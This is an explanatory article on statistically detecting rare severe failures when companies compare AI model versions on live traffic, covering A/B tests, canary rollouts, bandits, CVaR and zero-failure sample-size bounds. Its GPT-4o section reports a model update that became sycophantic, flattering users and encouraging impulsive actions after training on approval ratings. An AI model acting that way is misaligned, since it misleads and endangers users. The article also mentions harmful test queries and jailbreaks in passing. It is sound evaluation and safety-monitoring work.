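# Detecting rare failures when deployed AI model versions are compared: exploration schedules and sample sizes

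## Comparing model versions on live traffic

Companies that offer AI models as an online service replace them often. Before switching all users to a newer version, a company can let it answer some real requests and compare the results with those of the current version. How the company splits requests between the two versions determines how much it learns about each. A few days on a small share of traffic may be enough to show whether the new version is faster or whether users like it. But a severe failure that occurs once in ten thousand requests is much harder to detect, and a company can adopt a version without ever seeing the failure.

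The *incumbent* is the version in general use, and the *candidate* is the version that might replace it. A *version* can be a new model or the old model with a different setting, because a change of setting can also alter what users receive. For example, in January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning before it answered, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

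Developers normally test a candidate model on live traffic late in its evaluation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this order for ChatGPT. The company runs the candidate on fixed sets of test questions, has experts talk to it, checks it against a safety bar, and only then gives it to a small number of users. This is the last chance to catch failures that the earlier checks missed before the candidate reaches everybody.

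### Failures, graders and exposures

A *failure* is an output or action that counts as seriously unsafe under a fixed written criterion. Under most such criteria, examples include a chatbot encouraging a user to harm himself and a coding agent deleting a user's files without permission. The criterion is fixed because reading it more strictly halfway through the comparison would make a model look worse even if its behavior hadn't changed.

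The *grader* is the human or automated procedure that applies the criterion to decide whether each output is a failure. People cannot read every output on a busy service, so the grader is often another language model instructed to look for one kind of problem.

An *exposure* is one request that a given version handles. If a service receives a million requests a day and the candidate takes 1% of them, the candidate gets 10,000 exposures a day and the incumbent gets 990,000. Evidence about rare failures accumulates with each exposure, so the length of a trial in days is not very informative without the number of requests the candidate handled.

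### Four ways of dividing the traffic

In the simplest arrangement, the operator gives each version a weight that sets its percentage of requests, and the split stays fixed until somebody changes it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers this setting to customers who run models on its servers.

In a staged rollout, which software engineers also call a canary release, a few users are routed to the new version, more are added as confidence grows, and everyone is sent back to the old version if problems appear (*Canary Release*, 2014). Google's *Canarying Releases* includes evaluation of the partial deployment in its definition. For AI systems, *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) proposes giving the new version a share of traffic, for instance ten percent, and automatically returning to the old version if the new version's measurements get worse.

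The stages can also be groups of people instead of percentages. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 family as a preview to a small group of trusted partners (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). When the family's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached ChatGPT in July 2026, only users on paid plans could use it.

An *A/B test* randomly assigns requests or users to two versions and compares the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything except the version they get, so a difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the version. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a typical design for a coding assistant. Microsoft randomly selects a small fraction of its code editor's eligible users, divides them equally between the candidate and the production version, and keeps everything else the same. Most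 of its tests run for at least seven days so that no single day of the week dominates the result.

An A/B test and a staged rollout can use the same machinery, and engineers sometimes run them as one. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2022) defines a canary test as a controlled experiment in which the operator randomly assigns users to the current software or the release candidate, counts the errors on each side, and stops early if the candidate is doing worse. *Canary Release* advises keeping A/B tests and canary releases separate, partly because an A/B test can need days to gather enough data, whereas engineers want a canary release finished in minutes or hours. This difference matters a good deal for rare failures, because a rollout that finishes within hours may give the candidate very few exposures before it serves everyone.

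A *bandit algorithm* shifts traffic between versions as their results come in. It keeps changing each version's chance of receiving a visitor, whereas the simplest A/B test keeps those chances equal throughout (*Practical Batch Bayesian Sampling Algorithms for Online Adaptive Traffic Experimentation*, 2023). The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds wants to find the one that pays best without losing too much on the others. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) applies the idea to a company that chooses which version of its website each visitor sees, and contrasts it with a testing phase after which the company settles on one version for good. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) applies it to language models using Thompson sampling, which keeps a running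 count of each model's successes and failures and favours the models with the better record, while still giving the others some chance.

### Exploration schedules

*Exploitation* is sending traffic to the version that currently looks best, and *exploration* is sending it to other versions to learn about them. An *exploration schedule* is the rule that sets, over time, what share of traffic goes to versions other than the one currently preferred. All four arrangements have one. A fixed share stays constant. In a staged rollout, the share rises in steps until the candidate becomes the preferred version. An equal A/B test holds the share at half of the enrolled traffic for a week or two and then ends. A bandit algorithm adjusts the share based on results, so it can become very small for a version that starts badly.

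Designers can guarantee every version some traffic through *forced exploration*, which sends requests to each version regardless of its scores. *Forced Exploration in Bandit Problems* (Qi, Guo and Zhu, 2023) presents an algorithm that counts the requests since each version last received one. While all the counts are below a threshold, the next request goes to the version with the best average so far. When a version's count reaches the threshold, that version gets the next request regardless of its average, and its count returns to zero. With two versions and a constant threshold of 100, even a version with a terrible record handles about one request in every hundred. The algorithm also allows the threshold to grow, which makes forced requests rarer over time.

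The epsilon-greedy rule is simpler and has a similar effect. It sends each request, with a set probability, to a version picked at random. Another rule, explore-then-commit, explores for a set period and then uses only the version that did best, so a failure in a rejected version that has not appeared by the end of that period will never appear in the data.

### A failure rate as a random draw

The *failure rate*, written p, is the probability that a given version fails on a request drawn from the service's traffic. If p is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 requests will produce one failure on average, but any particular run of 10,000 may produce none, or two, or three. The number varies because nobody knows which requests will arrive, and because the model may answer the same request differently on another occasion.

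Suppose that the candidate fails severely on 1 request in 10,000 and the incumbent on 1 in 20,000. At one million requests a day, the candidate would produce about 100 failures daily and the incumbent about 50, so switching all traffic to the candidate would add more than 18,000 severe failures a year. Yet hardly any individual user would notice the difference. Someone who sent 20 requests a day would wait 500 days, on average, for a failure from the candidate and 1,000 days for one from the incumbent.

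These rates are invented, but real rates can be about this low. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate OpenAI's harassment policy, so about 1 in 2,100 would. To make the estimate before release, OpenAI had the model write a new final answer in past conversations and graded those answers automatically. It expected fewer violations in actual use because of additional safeguards.

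Raw failure counts can mislead when the traffic split is uneven, so only failure rates (failures divided by exposures) are comparable. If the candidate takes 1% of the traffic, it will produce about one failure a day and the incumbent about 50, even though the candidate has the higher failure rate.

Because the draws are random, any conclusion from them can be wrong. *Confidence* describes how reliable a method is. If the whole experiment were repeated many times, a method with 95% confidence would give a true statement at least 95% of the time. A particular statement from that method does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being true.

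A *false alarm* is a report of a difference where none exists. If the candidate and the incumbent both failed on 1 request in 20,000, their observed rates would still differ by chance on most days, and a careless test would sometimes lead to the conclusion that the candidate is worse. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. If the candidate fails twice as often, a test with 80% power will detect this in four experiments out of five. A test with low power will usually find no difference even when one exists, so such a result is poor evidence of safety. Microsoft similarly cautions that the absence of a statistically significant difference in its Copilot tests does not establish that two versions are equivalent.

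### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Somebody who asks whether live traffic has shown a candidate to be safe may have any of these in mind:

- Has this version ever failed?
- How often does it fail?
- Does it fail more often than the other version?
- Which version has the lower average loss?

The same data can be enough to answer one question about the versions but not the others. For example, the candidate might handle 10,000 requests in a day and fail once, while the incumbent handles 990,000 and fails 50 times.

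One confirmed failure is enough to show that the candidate can fail, and no later data can change that. If no failures have been observed, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of exposures. For example, no failures in 10,000 exposures would be weak evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

How often the version fails is much less clear. The observed rate is 1 in 10,000, but a version with half or three times that rate could easily produce one failure in a day. OpenAI's harassment figure is an estimate of this kind of rate for one model on its own.

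Judging whether the candidate fails more often than the incumbent requires accounting for the uncertainty in both rates. The candidate's observed rate is about double the incumbent's, but one day's data cannot show whether the candidate is less safe. A candidate with the incumbent's rate of 1 failure in 20,000 requests would still fail at least once on about 39% of such days. Operators do act on comparisons of this kind. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

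*Average loss* is the mean score across all requests, where each score measures how bad the result was. The score might be high for a useless answer, lower for a slow one and zero for a good one. Every request contributes to the average, so 10,000 exposures may provide a lot of information about it even when they provide almost none about rare failures. Most A/B test metrics that companies use are of this type. Microsoft's measures for Copilot include the mean number of suggestions that each user accepts or dismisses and the mean delay before a suggestion appears. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use.

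A candidate version can have a lower average loss than the current one but a higher failure rate. Good averages can also hide common problems. In April 2025, users who tried an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed to like it, and the company released it to everyone. Within days, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals to detect this.

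### Three starting assumptions

The basic calculations of sample size rest on three assumptions, all of which real services strain.

They assume that requests are independent, so that a failure on one doesn't change the chance of a failure on the next. Requests from the same person or conversation often break this assumption. Ten failures in one conversation are weaker evidence of the failure rate than ten failures in ten unrelated conversations, so the unit of assignment matters. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on the AI tutor of Khan Academy, an online learning platform. Most of them assign whole conversations to versions, which yields more independent data points than assigning whole users, though one student may then meet both versions. For large interface changes, the team assigns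 by user instead.

The calculations also assume that the mix of traffic is stable over time and the same for both versions. Lindon and Malek borrow an illustration from the statistician Abraham Wald, in which two guns fire at a target simultaneously in gusty wind. Each gun's chance of a hit changes from shot to shot, but the wind affects both alike, so the comparison remains fair. Random assignment at the same moment protects an A/B test in the same way. A rollout to paying customers only lacks this protection, because those customers may ask for different things from everyone else. Even in a fair comparison, the absolute failure rate depends on the period in which the operator measured it.

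Finally, they assume a grader that makes no errors. Measured against human judgement, Khan Academy's automated grader for mathematical mistakes wrongly flags 5% of correct cases and misses 41% of real mistakes. Udeshi and colleagues correct their results for such errors, and their grader looks for mistakes far more common than 1 in 10,000. If a grader with those error rates checked 10,000 of the candidate's answers containing one severe failure, it would wrongly flag about 500 answers and have about a 40% chance of missing the failure.

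## What average loss leaves out

Average loss gives every request the same weight, and nearly all requests end without a severe failure. A rare failure therefore changes the average much only if its loss is very large. Separating the requests that end in a failure from those that do not helps show how large that loss must be.

The *ordinary loss*, m, is the mean loss over requests without a failure. L is the mean loss of a failure, on the same scale. For a version with failure rate p,

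average loss = (1 − p) × m + p × L.

When the failure rate p is very small, 1 − p is almost 1, so the average loss is approximately m + pL, where m is the ordinary loss and L is the loss from a failure.

In the earlier example, the candidate fails on 1 request in 10,000 and the incumbent on 1 in 20,000. Suppose the candidate is slightly better at everyday work, with an ordinary loss of 0.19 against 0.20, and L is 50, which makes a failure about 250 times as bad as a typical answer. Failures then add 0.005 to the candidate's average loss and 0.0025 to the incumbent's, bringing the averages to about 0.195 and 0.2025. The candidate has the lower average loss even though it would double the number of severe failures.

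The arithmetic behind this result is correct. Over 20,000 requests, switching to the candidate reduces ordinary loss by 200 units and adds one failure, which adds 50 units. The incumbent would have the lower average loss only if L, the loss from one failure, were above 200.

### Quantiles, the worst case and CVaR

Other summaries of the same losses lead to different conclusions. The 99.9% *quantile*, known in finance as value at risk, is the smallest loss that at least 99.9% of requests do not exceed. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, point out that it stays the same however large the losses beyond it become. In the example, failures make up less than 0.1% of either version's requests, so each version's quantile is its ordinary loss. The quantile favours the candidate, and would still do so if the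 loss from each failure were a million.

The *worst case* is the largest loss that can occur. Here it is 50 for both versions, so it doesn't distinguish a version that fails every day from one that fails once a century. In live data, comparing the largest observed losses is also biased against the version with more exposures, because the largest loss can rise but not fall as exposures accumulate.

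*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the mean loss over the worst stated fraction of requests, here 0.1%. Suppose for simplicity that all of a version's ordinary requests have the same loss. In 10,000 requests to the candidate, the worst 0.1% are one failure at 50 and nine ordinary requests at 0.19, with a mean loss of about 5.2. In 20,000 requests to the incumbent, the worst 0.1% are one failure at 50 and nineteen ordinary requests at 0.20, with a mean loss of about 2.7. The candidate's CVaR is therefore nearly twice the incumbent's.

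| Measure (L = 50) | Incumbent | Candidate | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.2025 | 0.195 | Candidate |
| 99.9% quantile | 0.20 | 0.19 | Candidate |
| Worst case | 50 | 50 | Neither |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 2.7 | 5.2 | Incumbent |

The calculation fills up the worst ten requests with nine of the candidate's 9,999 identical ordinary ones because simpler definitions would fail here. As Sarykalin and colleagues note, CVaR is not in general the average of the losses above the quantile, which here would be 50 for both versions. Including the losses equal to the quantile would bring in every request and give the plain average loss. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compare several definitions of CVaR, also called expected shortfall, and find that they can disagree when losses come in jumps, as they do with severe failures.

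The result also depends on the fraction chosen. With L at 50, the incumbent does better on CVaR for any fraction between 0.005% and about 25%, while the candidate does better for larger fractions, as it does on the plain average. In this example, using the worst 0.1% has almost the same effect as keeping the average and multiplying L by 1,000, so somebody who adopts CVaR to avoid deciding how much weight to give failures still decides it indirectly. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one model that can adapt to different CVaR fractions in use, but leaves open how to choose the fraction for a particular service.

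Average and CVaR can also disagree about real models, though the best example is modest. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used three language models to judge eleven models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts, and computed the mean risk score and the CVaR over the worst 5%, or about 45 prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher CVaR (3.782 against 3.499). *SHARP* presents this as part of a wider pattern in which averages hide the worst behaviour. But this was the only pair that the two measures ranked differently, and some neighbouring models are too close to separate statistically, so the reversal may be chance. The averages probably left out little because the prompts were chosen for their difficulty and the worst 5% of such a set is not rare.

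### A test in which nothing fails

If the loss from each failure is 400 instead of 50, failures add 0.04 to the candidate's average loss and 0.02 to the incumbent's, bringing the averages to about 0.23 and 0.22. The candidate now has the higher average loss, so an operator who knew the true averages would keep the incumbent.

An A/B test only estimates each version's average loss. If each version handles 10,000 requests, the candidate has about a 37% chance of showing no failure and the incumbent about a 61% chance. Multiplying these gives a 22% chance that neither version shows one. In that case, the measured averages include only ordinary losses, 0.19 for the candidate and 0.20 for the incumbent, so the candidate looks better.

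Tests that do contain failures can go wrong in the same way. Each failure adds 0.04 to a version's measured average loss, more than the candidate's 0.01 advantage in ordinary loss, so the candidate wins whenever it shows no more failures than the incumbent. Even if the operator chooses the right criterion and assigns the right loss to each failure, and the test measures ordinary loss perfectly, it picks the worse version about 53% of the time.

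The two examples contain different faults. With L at 50, the average is correct but may be the *wrong criterion*, since many people would not accept twice as many severe failures in return for slightly better everyday answers. With L at 400, the average is the right criterion, but the estimate is bad because of *missing failures*, meaning that the sample contains too few failures or none. A third fault, *unrecorded harm*, appears in neither example. It arises when the loss omits some damage because nobody told the grader to look for it. Collecting more requests helps only with missing failures.

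### The case for averages

Developers still have a reason to use averages. Average loss multiplied by the number of requests is total loss, so anyone who wants the least total harm should choose the version with the lower average, provided that L is right. If L assigns the right loss to a failure, the total includes all of that failure's harm.

Averages also use every request. If ordinary losses vary between requests with a standard deviation of 0.3, then with 10,000 exposures per version, the estimated difference in ordinary loss has a standard error of about 0.004, which is small enough to distinguish a gap of 0.01 from chance.

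Risk theory also allows the average as a measure of risk. Sarykalin and colleagues list both the mean and the maximum among the *coherent* measures of risk, which satisfy basic consistency rules. For example, a version whose losses are never larger than another's cannot count as riskier. But the mean does not penalize spread. It treats a loss of 0.005 on every request as equal to a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 50 on each request. Whether those are equally bad is a value judgment that mathematics cannot settle.

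The main reply is that there is no agreed way to set L, which requires weighing a slightly better answer for everybody against a chatbot encouraging one user to harm himself. In the example, a reviewer who sets L at 150 would adopt the candidate, while a colleague who sets it at 250 would reject the candidate on the same data. Some people will also object to making this trade-off at all, because most of those who get the better answers don't suffer the failures.

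A few failures have a cost that can be measured in money. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, study models that generate far too much text or repeat themselves endlessly. They describe both behaviours as rare under ordinary prompts, invisible in average-case evaluation, and disproportionately costly when they occur. An operator can at least count the text it paid to generate, but most failures that matter for safety have no comparable measure of cost.

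The estimate is noisy even when L is correct. With L at 400 and 10,000 exposures per version, failures alone give the measured difference in average loss a standard error of about 0.05, five times the true difference of 0.01. A higher L makes the result depend more on a handful of requests, so the advantage of using every request shrinks as failures become more serious.

A developer can avoid weighing severe failures against other losses by keeping them out of the average and setting a separate limit on them. Abhishek and colleagues suggest excluding every model whose CVaR exceeds a stated tolerance before comparing the rest. Somebody still has to choose the tolerance, but an explicit limit is easier to argue about than a weight hidden in an average.

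### One answer against ten thousand

Missed failures can change which model looks safer in real comparisons as well as in invented examples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a public test set, to five models trained to refuse such requests. The queries are blunt. One asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details, and none uses a *jailbreak*, a wording designed to get around a model's refusals.

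Each model first gave one *greedy* answer to each query, choosing the most probable next piece of text at every step. It then answered each query 10,000 times with the usual randomness. Another language model, trained as a judge, scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the team counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
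|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding, with about five harmful answers each. Under repeated sampling, Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B. The order reversed after 1,000 samples per query, and by 10,000 Llama-3.1-8B was ten percentage points worse. A tester who stopped before the reversal would have judged Llama-3.1-8B safer.

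A query's *elicitation probability*, q, is the probability that it produces a failure each time the model's answer is sampled. The chance of at least one failure in k answers is 1 − (1 − q)^k. A query with q of 1 in 10,000 will almost never produce a failure in a single answer, but has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) uses the same formula and finds that greedy evaluation can substantially understate risk. In its results, the share of risk that greedy evaluation misses tends to be larger for more capable models.

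The table, however, gives the percentage of queries on which a model failed at least once, not the percentage of its answers that were harmful. A model that answers ten of the queries harmfully half the time and never fails on the rest would produce about sixteen times as many harmful answers overall as a model that fails once in a thousand answers on every query. Yet after 10,000 samples per query, the first model would have failed on 3% of the queries and the second on practically all of them. So the reversal does not establish that Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers more often on average.

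The judge's errors also accumulate over so many samples, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the queries even for a perfectly safe model. But false alarms cannot explain the whole result. If they were equally common for every model, they could account for at most the 17.9% recorded for Olmo-3-7B, far below the figures for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

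A more basic limit is that all these queries ask for something harmful, whereas most users of a deployed service do not. Angell and colleagues leave estimates for realistic traffic to future work. Their figures are therefore of little use for estimating p, but they do show that a single pass through a test set can miss most of the possible failures. To avoid sampling each query 10,000 times, the team samples from a deliberately unsafe variant of the model and corrects for the difference, a method called importance sampling.

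### Why CVaR still needs samples from the tail

CVaR focuses on the worst requests, but an operator still has to estimate it from requests that the version has handled. With 10,000 exposures, the worst 0.1% are ten requests. At L = 50, the candidate's measured CVaR is 0.19 if those ten include no failure, about 5.2 if they include one and about 10.2 if they include two. The incumbent's measured CVaR rises by nearly the same amount with each failure.

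The candidate therefore has the lower measured CVaR whenever it shows no more failures than the incumbent. At 10,000 exposures each, this happens in 53% of tests, the same tests in which average loss led to the wrong choice at L = 400. Switching to CVaR does not improve the odds of a correct choice, because failures that were not observed are missing from both calculations. Bandit algorithms that optimise CVaR instead of average loss have the same limitation.

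Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR can be quite misleading without a good model of the largest losses, and that past data often contain too few large losses to build such a model. They report simulations by Yamai and Yoshiba of a portfolio of 1,000 loans, with default rates between 0.1% and 1%. Estimates of CVaR and of the quantile had similar errors when defaults were relatively common, but CVaR had larger errors when defaults were rare. Sarykalin and colleagues object to comparing the two at the same percentage, because they then measure different parts of the distribution. That objection seems right, so the quantile's steadiness is not a strong reason to use it for detecting rare failures. In the example of the two versions, the 99.9% quantile is steady because failures do not affect it.

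One could try to infer the unseen losses from milder bad results. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tests forecasts that score each evaluation input by how close it comes to causing a failure, then extrapolate from the highest scores. The inputs were toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and the score was the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models tested, the forecast was lower than the highest score in deployment. Such a forecast can fail when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation set lacks, and using a different formula on the same evaluation set can't make up for the missing inputs.

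### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A larger A/B test would probably not have stopped the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. By OpenAI's account, the ratings, preferences and usage patterns from the test were favourable, and results on the company's fixed test sets were generally good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and no evaluation in the deployment process tracked it. OpenAI launched the update because the metrics were good, despite the testers' impressions, and later called the decision wrong.

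*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes the test in more detail. OpenAI entered several candidates, and one, known internally as HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user with over-the-top language.

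The harm here went unrecorded, and worse, the measurements may have counted some of it as a benefit. If a user gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer, the flattery lowers the measured loss. The developers had also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training, so the A/B test scored the candidate partly on the kind of approval it had been trained to elicit. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, blames too much attention to short-term feedback.

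The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning all traffic to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That previous version was also a flawed baseline. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was one of those updates. Even with a grader for sycophancy, comparing the candidate with it would have shown only whether the candidate was worse, not whether either version was acceptable.

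None of this is evidence about rare events. Users began complaining right away, which suggests that the flattery was common. OpenAI could also measure it in ordinary traffic once it had a grader for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports early A/B tests of gpt-5-main, the model that replaced GPT-4o. In a random sample of responses, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent in responses to free users and 75% less prevalent in responses to paying users than with the most recent GPT-4o.

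The same document describes emotional dependency and mental distress as harder to measure, partly because they appear to be rare. For harms like these, writing a criterion and adding it to the loss only lets the operator record cases that occur. The operator must also collect enough exposures to see any.

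## How many requests it takes to see a rare failure

If a version fails on a request with probability p, it handles that request safely with probability 1 − p. When requests are independent, the probability that it handles n of them without a single failure is

(1 − p)^n.

The candidate in the running example fails on about 1 in 10,000 requests, so the chance of seeing no failures is about 90% after 1,000 requests and 5% after 30,000.

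To turn this into a sample size, the operator first chooses δ, the largest acceptable chance of missing the failure. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to δ and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln δ. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / p.

With δ at 5%, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure, the operator therefore needs enough traffic to produce about three on average.

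| Failure rate | Exposures for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Exposures for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising the chance of seeing a failure at least once from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more requests, but seeing a failure that is ten times rarer, with the same certainty, takes ten times as many.

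Real failure rates span much of this range. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's graders found various problems in ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4. The graders found disallowed sexual content in about 110 of every 100,000 responses and disallowed self-harm content in 3.7. By the formula, a 95% chance of seeing the sexual content would take about 2,700 exposures, and the same chance of seeing the self-harm content would take about 81,000.

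Fixed sets of test prompts are usually much smaller than the number needed to see a rare failure. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a model that fails on 1 prompt in 10,000 would have a 94.9% chance of completing 520 prompts without a failure.

### What a clean run rules out

After a run with no failures, the operator knows n and wants to know which failure rates are still plausible. Solving (1 − U)^n = δ for U gives the *zero-failure bound*:

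U = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n.

If a candidate handles n requests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some surgeons were claiming zero deaths or complications in their series of operations. After 10,000 requests without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 3,300, so the run cannot rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

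If the true failure rate were above the bound, a run of that length with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The 95% confidence level applies to the method rather than to any single result.

Suppose a developer tests a hundred candidates on 29,956 exposures each, and all of them have failure rates slightly above 1 in 10,000. About five will show no failures, and the bound will wrongly put their rates below 1 in 10,000. The method is right about the other 95, consistent with its 95% confidence level, but every candidate that passed has a rate the test was meant to exclude. If most candidates were much safer, most of the clean runs would come from safe candidates. The developer cannot tell from one clean run which situation applies.

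The bound is also an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that guidance from drug regulators can make some side effects look more common than they are, because it uses the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that nobody saw in trials and that patients reported only after the drug went on sale.

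A clean run also does little to distinguish between nearby failure rates. Over 29,956 exposures, a version that fails on 1 request in 10,000 has a 5% chance of a clean run, and one that fails on 1 in 20,000 has a 22% chance. A clean run is therefore only about 4.5 times as likely from the safer version. Kaur calculates that the operator would need about 46,000 clean exposures to raise that ratio to 10, and 92,000 to raise it to 100. Comparing two versions whose rates are both unknown is harder still.

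### When a few failures appear

The *Clopper-Pearson limit* extends the bound to runs that contain failures. After k failures in n exposures, the upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability δ. It is calculated from exact binomial probabilities, so it is valid even for very small counts.

| Failures seen | 95% upper limit after 10,000 exposures | Exposures needed to put the limit at 1 in 10,000 |
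|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 3,300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 2,100 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,600 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,300 | 77,500 |

A single observed failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. If the candidate fails once in 10,000 exposures, the two-sided 95% interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800.

Seeing exactly one failure can even be evidence for the lower of two failure rates. In 29,956 exposures, a version that fails on 1 request in 10,000 would average three failures, and one that fails on 1 in 20,000 would average one and a half. Exactly one failure is about 2.2 times as likely from the second version.

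The count must include every failure, because a developer who restarts the test after each one, without changing the version, will eventually get a clean run from any version that sometimes works. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, ten attempts at 29,956 clean exposures have about a 40% chance of producing at least one clean run.

The number of failures and the number of exposures must also be counted in the same unit. Kaur discusses Anthropic's reported test of its model Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But the model answered each prompt five times, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The published figures therefore cannot be used to calculate the rate per response, which is more useful because users receive individual responses.

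### How much a prior contributes

Most people reading a test result want to know the probability that this version's failure rate is below some level. Bayesian methods calculate this probability directly, but they require a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the developer believed about the failure rate before the test.

A convenient prior is the beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). It is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* exposures. After *n* clean exposures, it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). The table applies three priors to the same 10,000 clean exposures. The first treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The second, the *Jeffreys prior*, is another standard choice for someone who claims no prior knowledge. The third assumes that the candidate will probably resemble the incumbent, which fails on 1 request in 20,000.

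| Prior | 95% upper limit | Mean estimate of p |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Incumbent-based, Beta(1, 19,999) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30,000 |

The uniform prior gives practically the same limit as the rule of three. The incumbent-based prior gives a limit one third as high because it adds the equivalent of 20,000 exposures that the candidate never handled.

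*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives a medical example with a larger gap. An established contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the new agent's rate below 1.8%. With a prior centred on the old agent's rate, the 95% limit is 0.11%.

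They prefer the second answer. A supposedly neutral prior, they point out, gives even odds that more than half of all patients will react, which nobody believes. That criticism seems right, and it applies equally to chatbots, where the same prior would give even odds of severe failure on more than half of requests. But an incumbent-based prior assumes that the new version resembles the old one, which is what the test is meant to find out. This assumption is more reasonable after a small change of settings than after a new round of training. A developer who uses such a prior should therefore also report the limit calculated without it.

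Routine data handling can also introduce a prior. Williams and colleagues estimate rates as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of failures in N responses. This is the mean estimate under the Jeffreys prior, and it keeps the estimated rate above zero for a category with no observed failures. Under the uniform prior, the estimate for such a category would be about twice as high. The choice of prior hardly matters once there are dozens of failures.

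### Graders that miss failures

All these calculations assume a perfect grader. Let s be the grader's *sensitivity*, the probability that it catches a real failure. The chance that a request produces a failure and the grader catches it is sp, so the required number of exposures becomes

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / (sp).

If s is 0.6, the operator needs about 49,900 exposures instead of 29,956 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the candidate's failures. The zero-failure bound rises from 3/n to 3/(sn).

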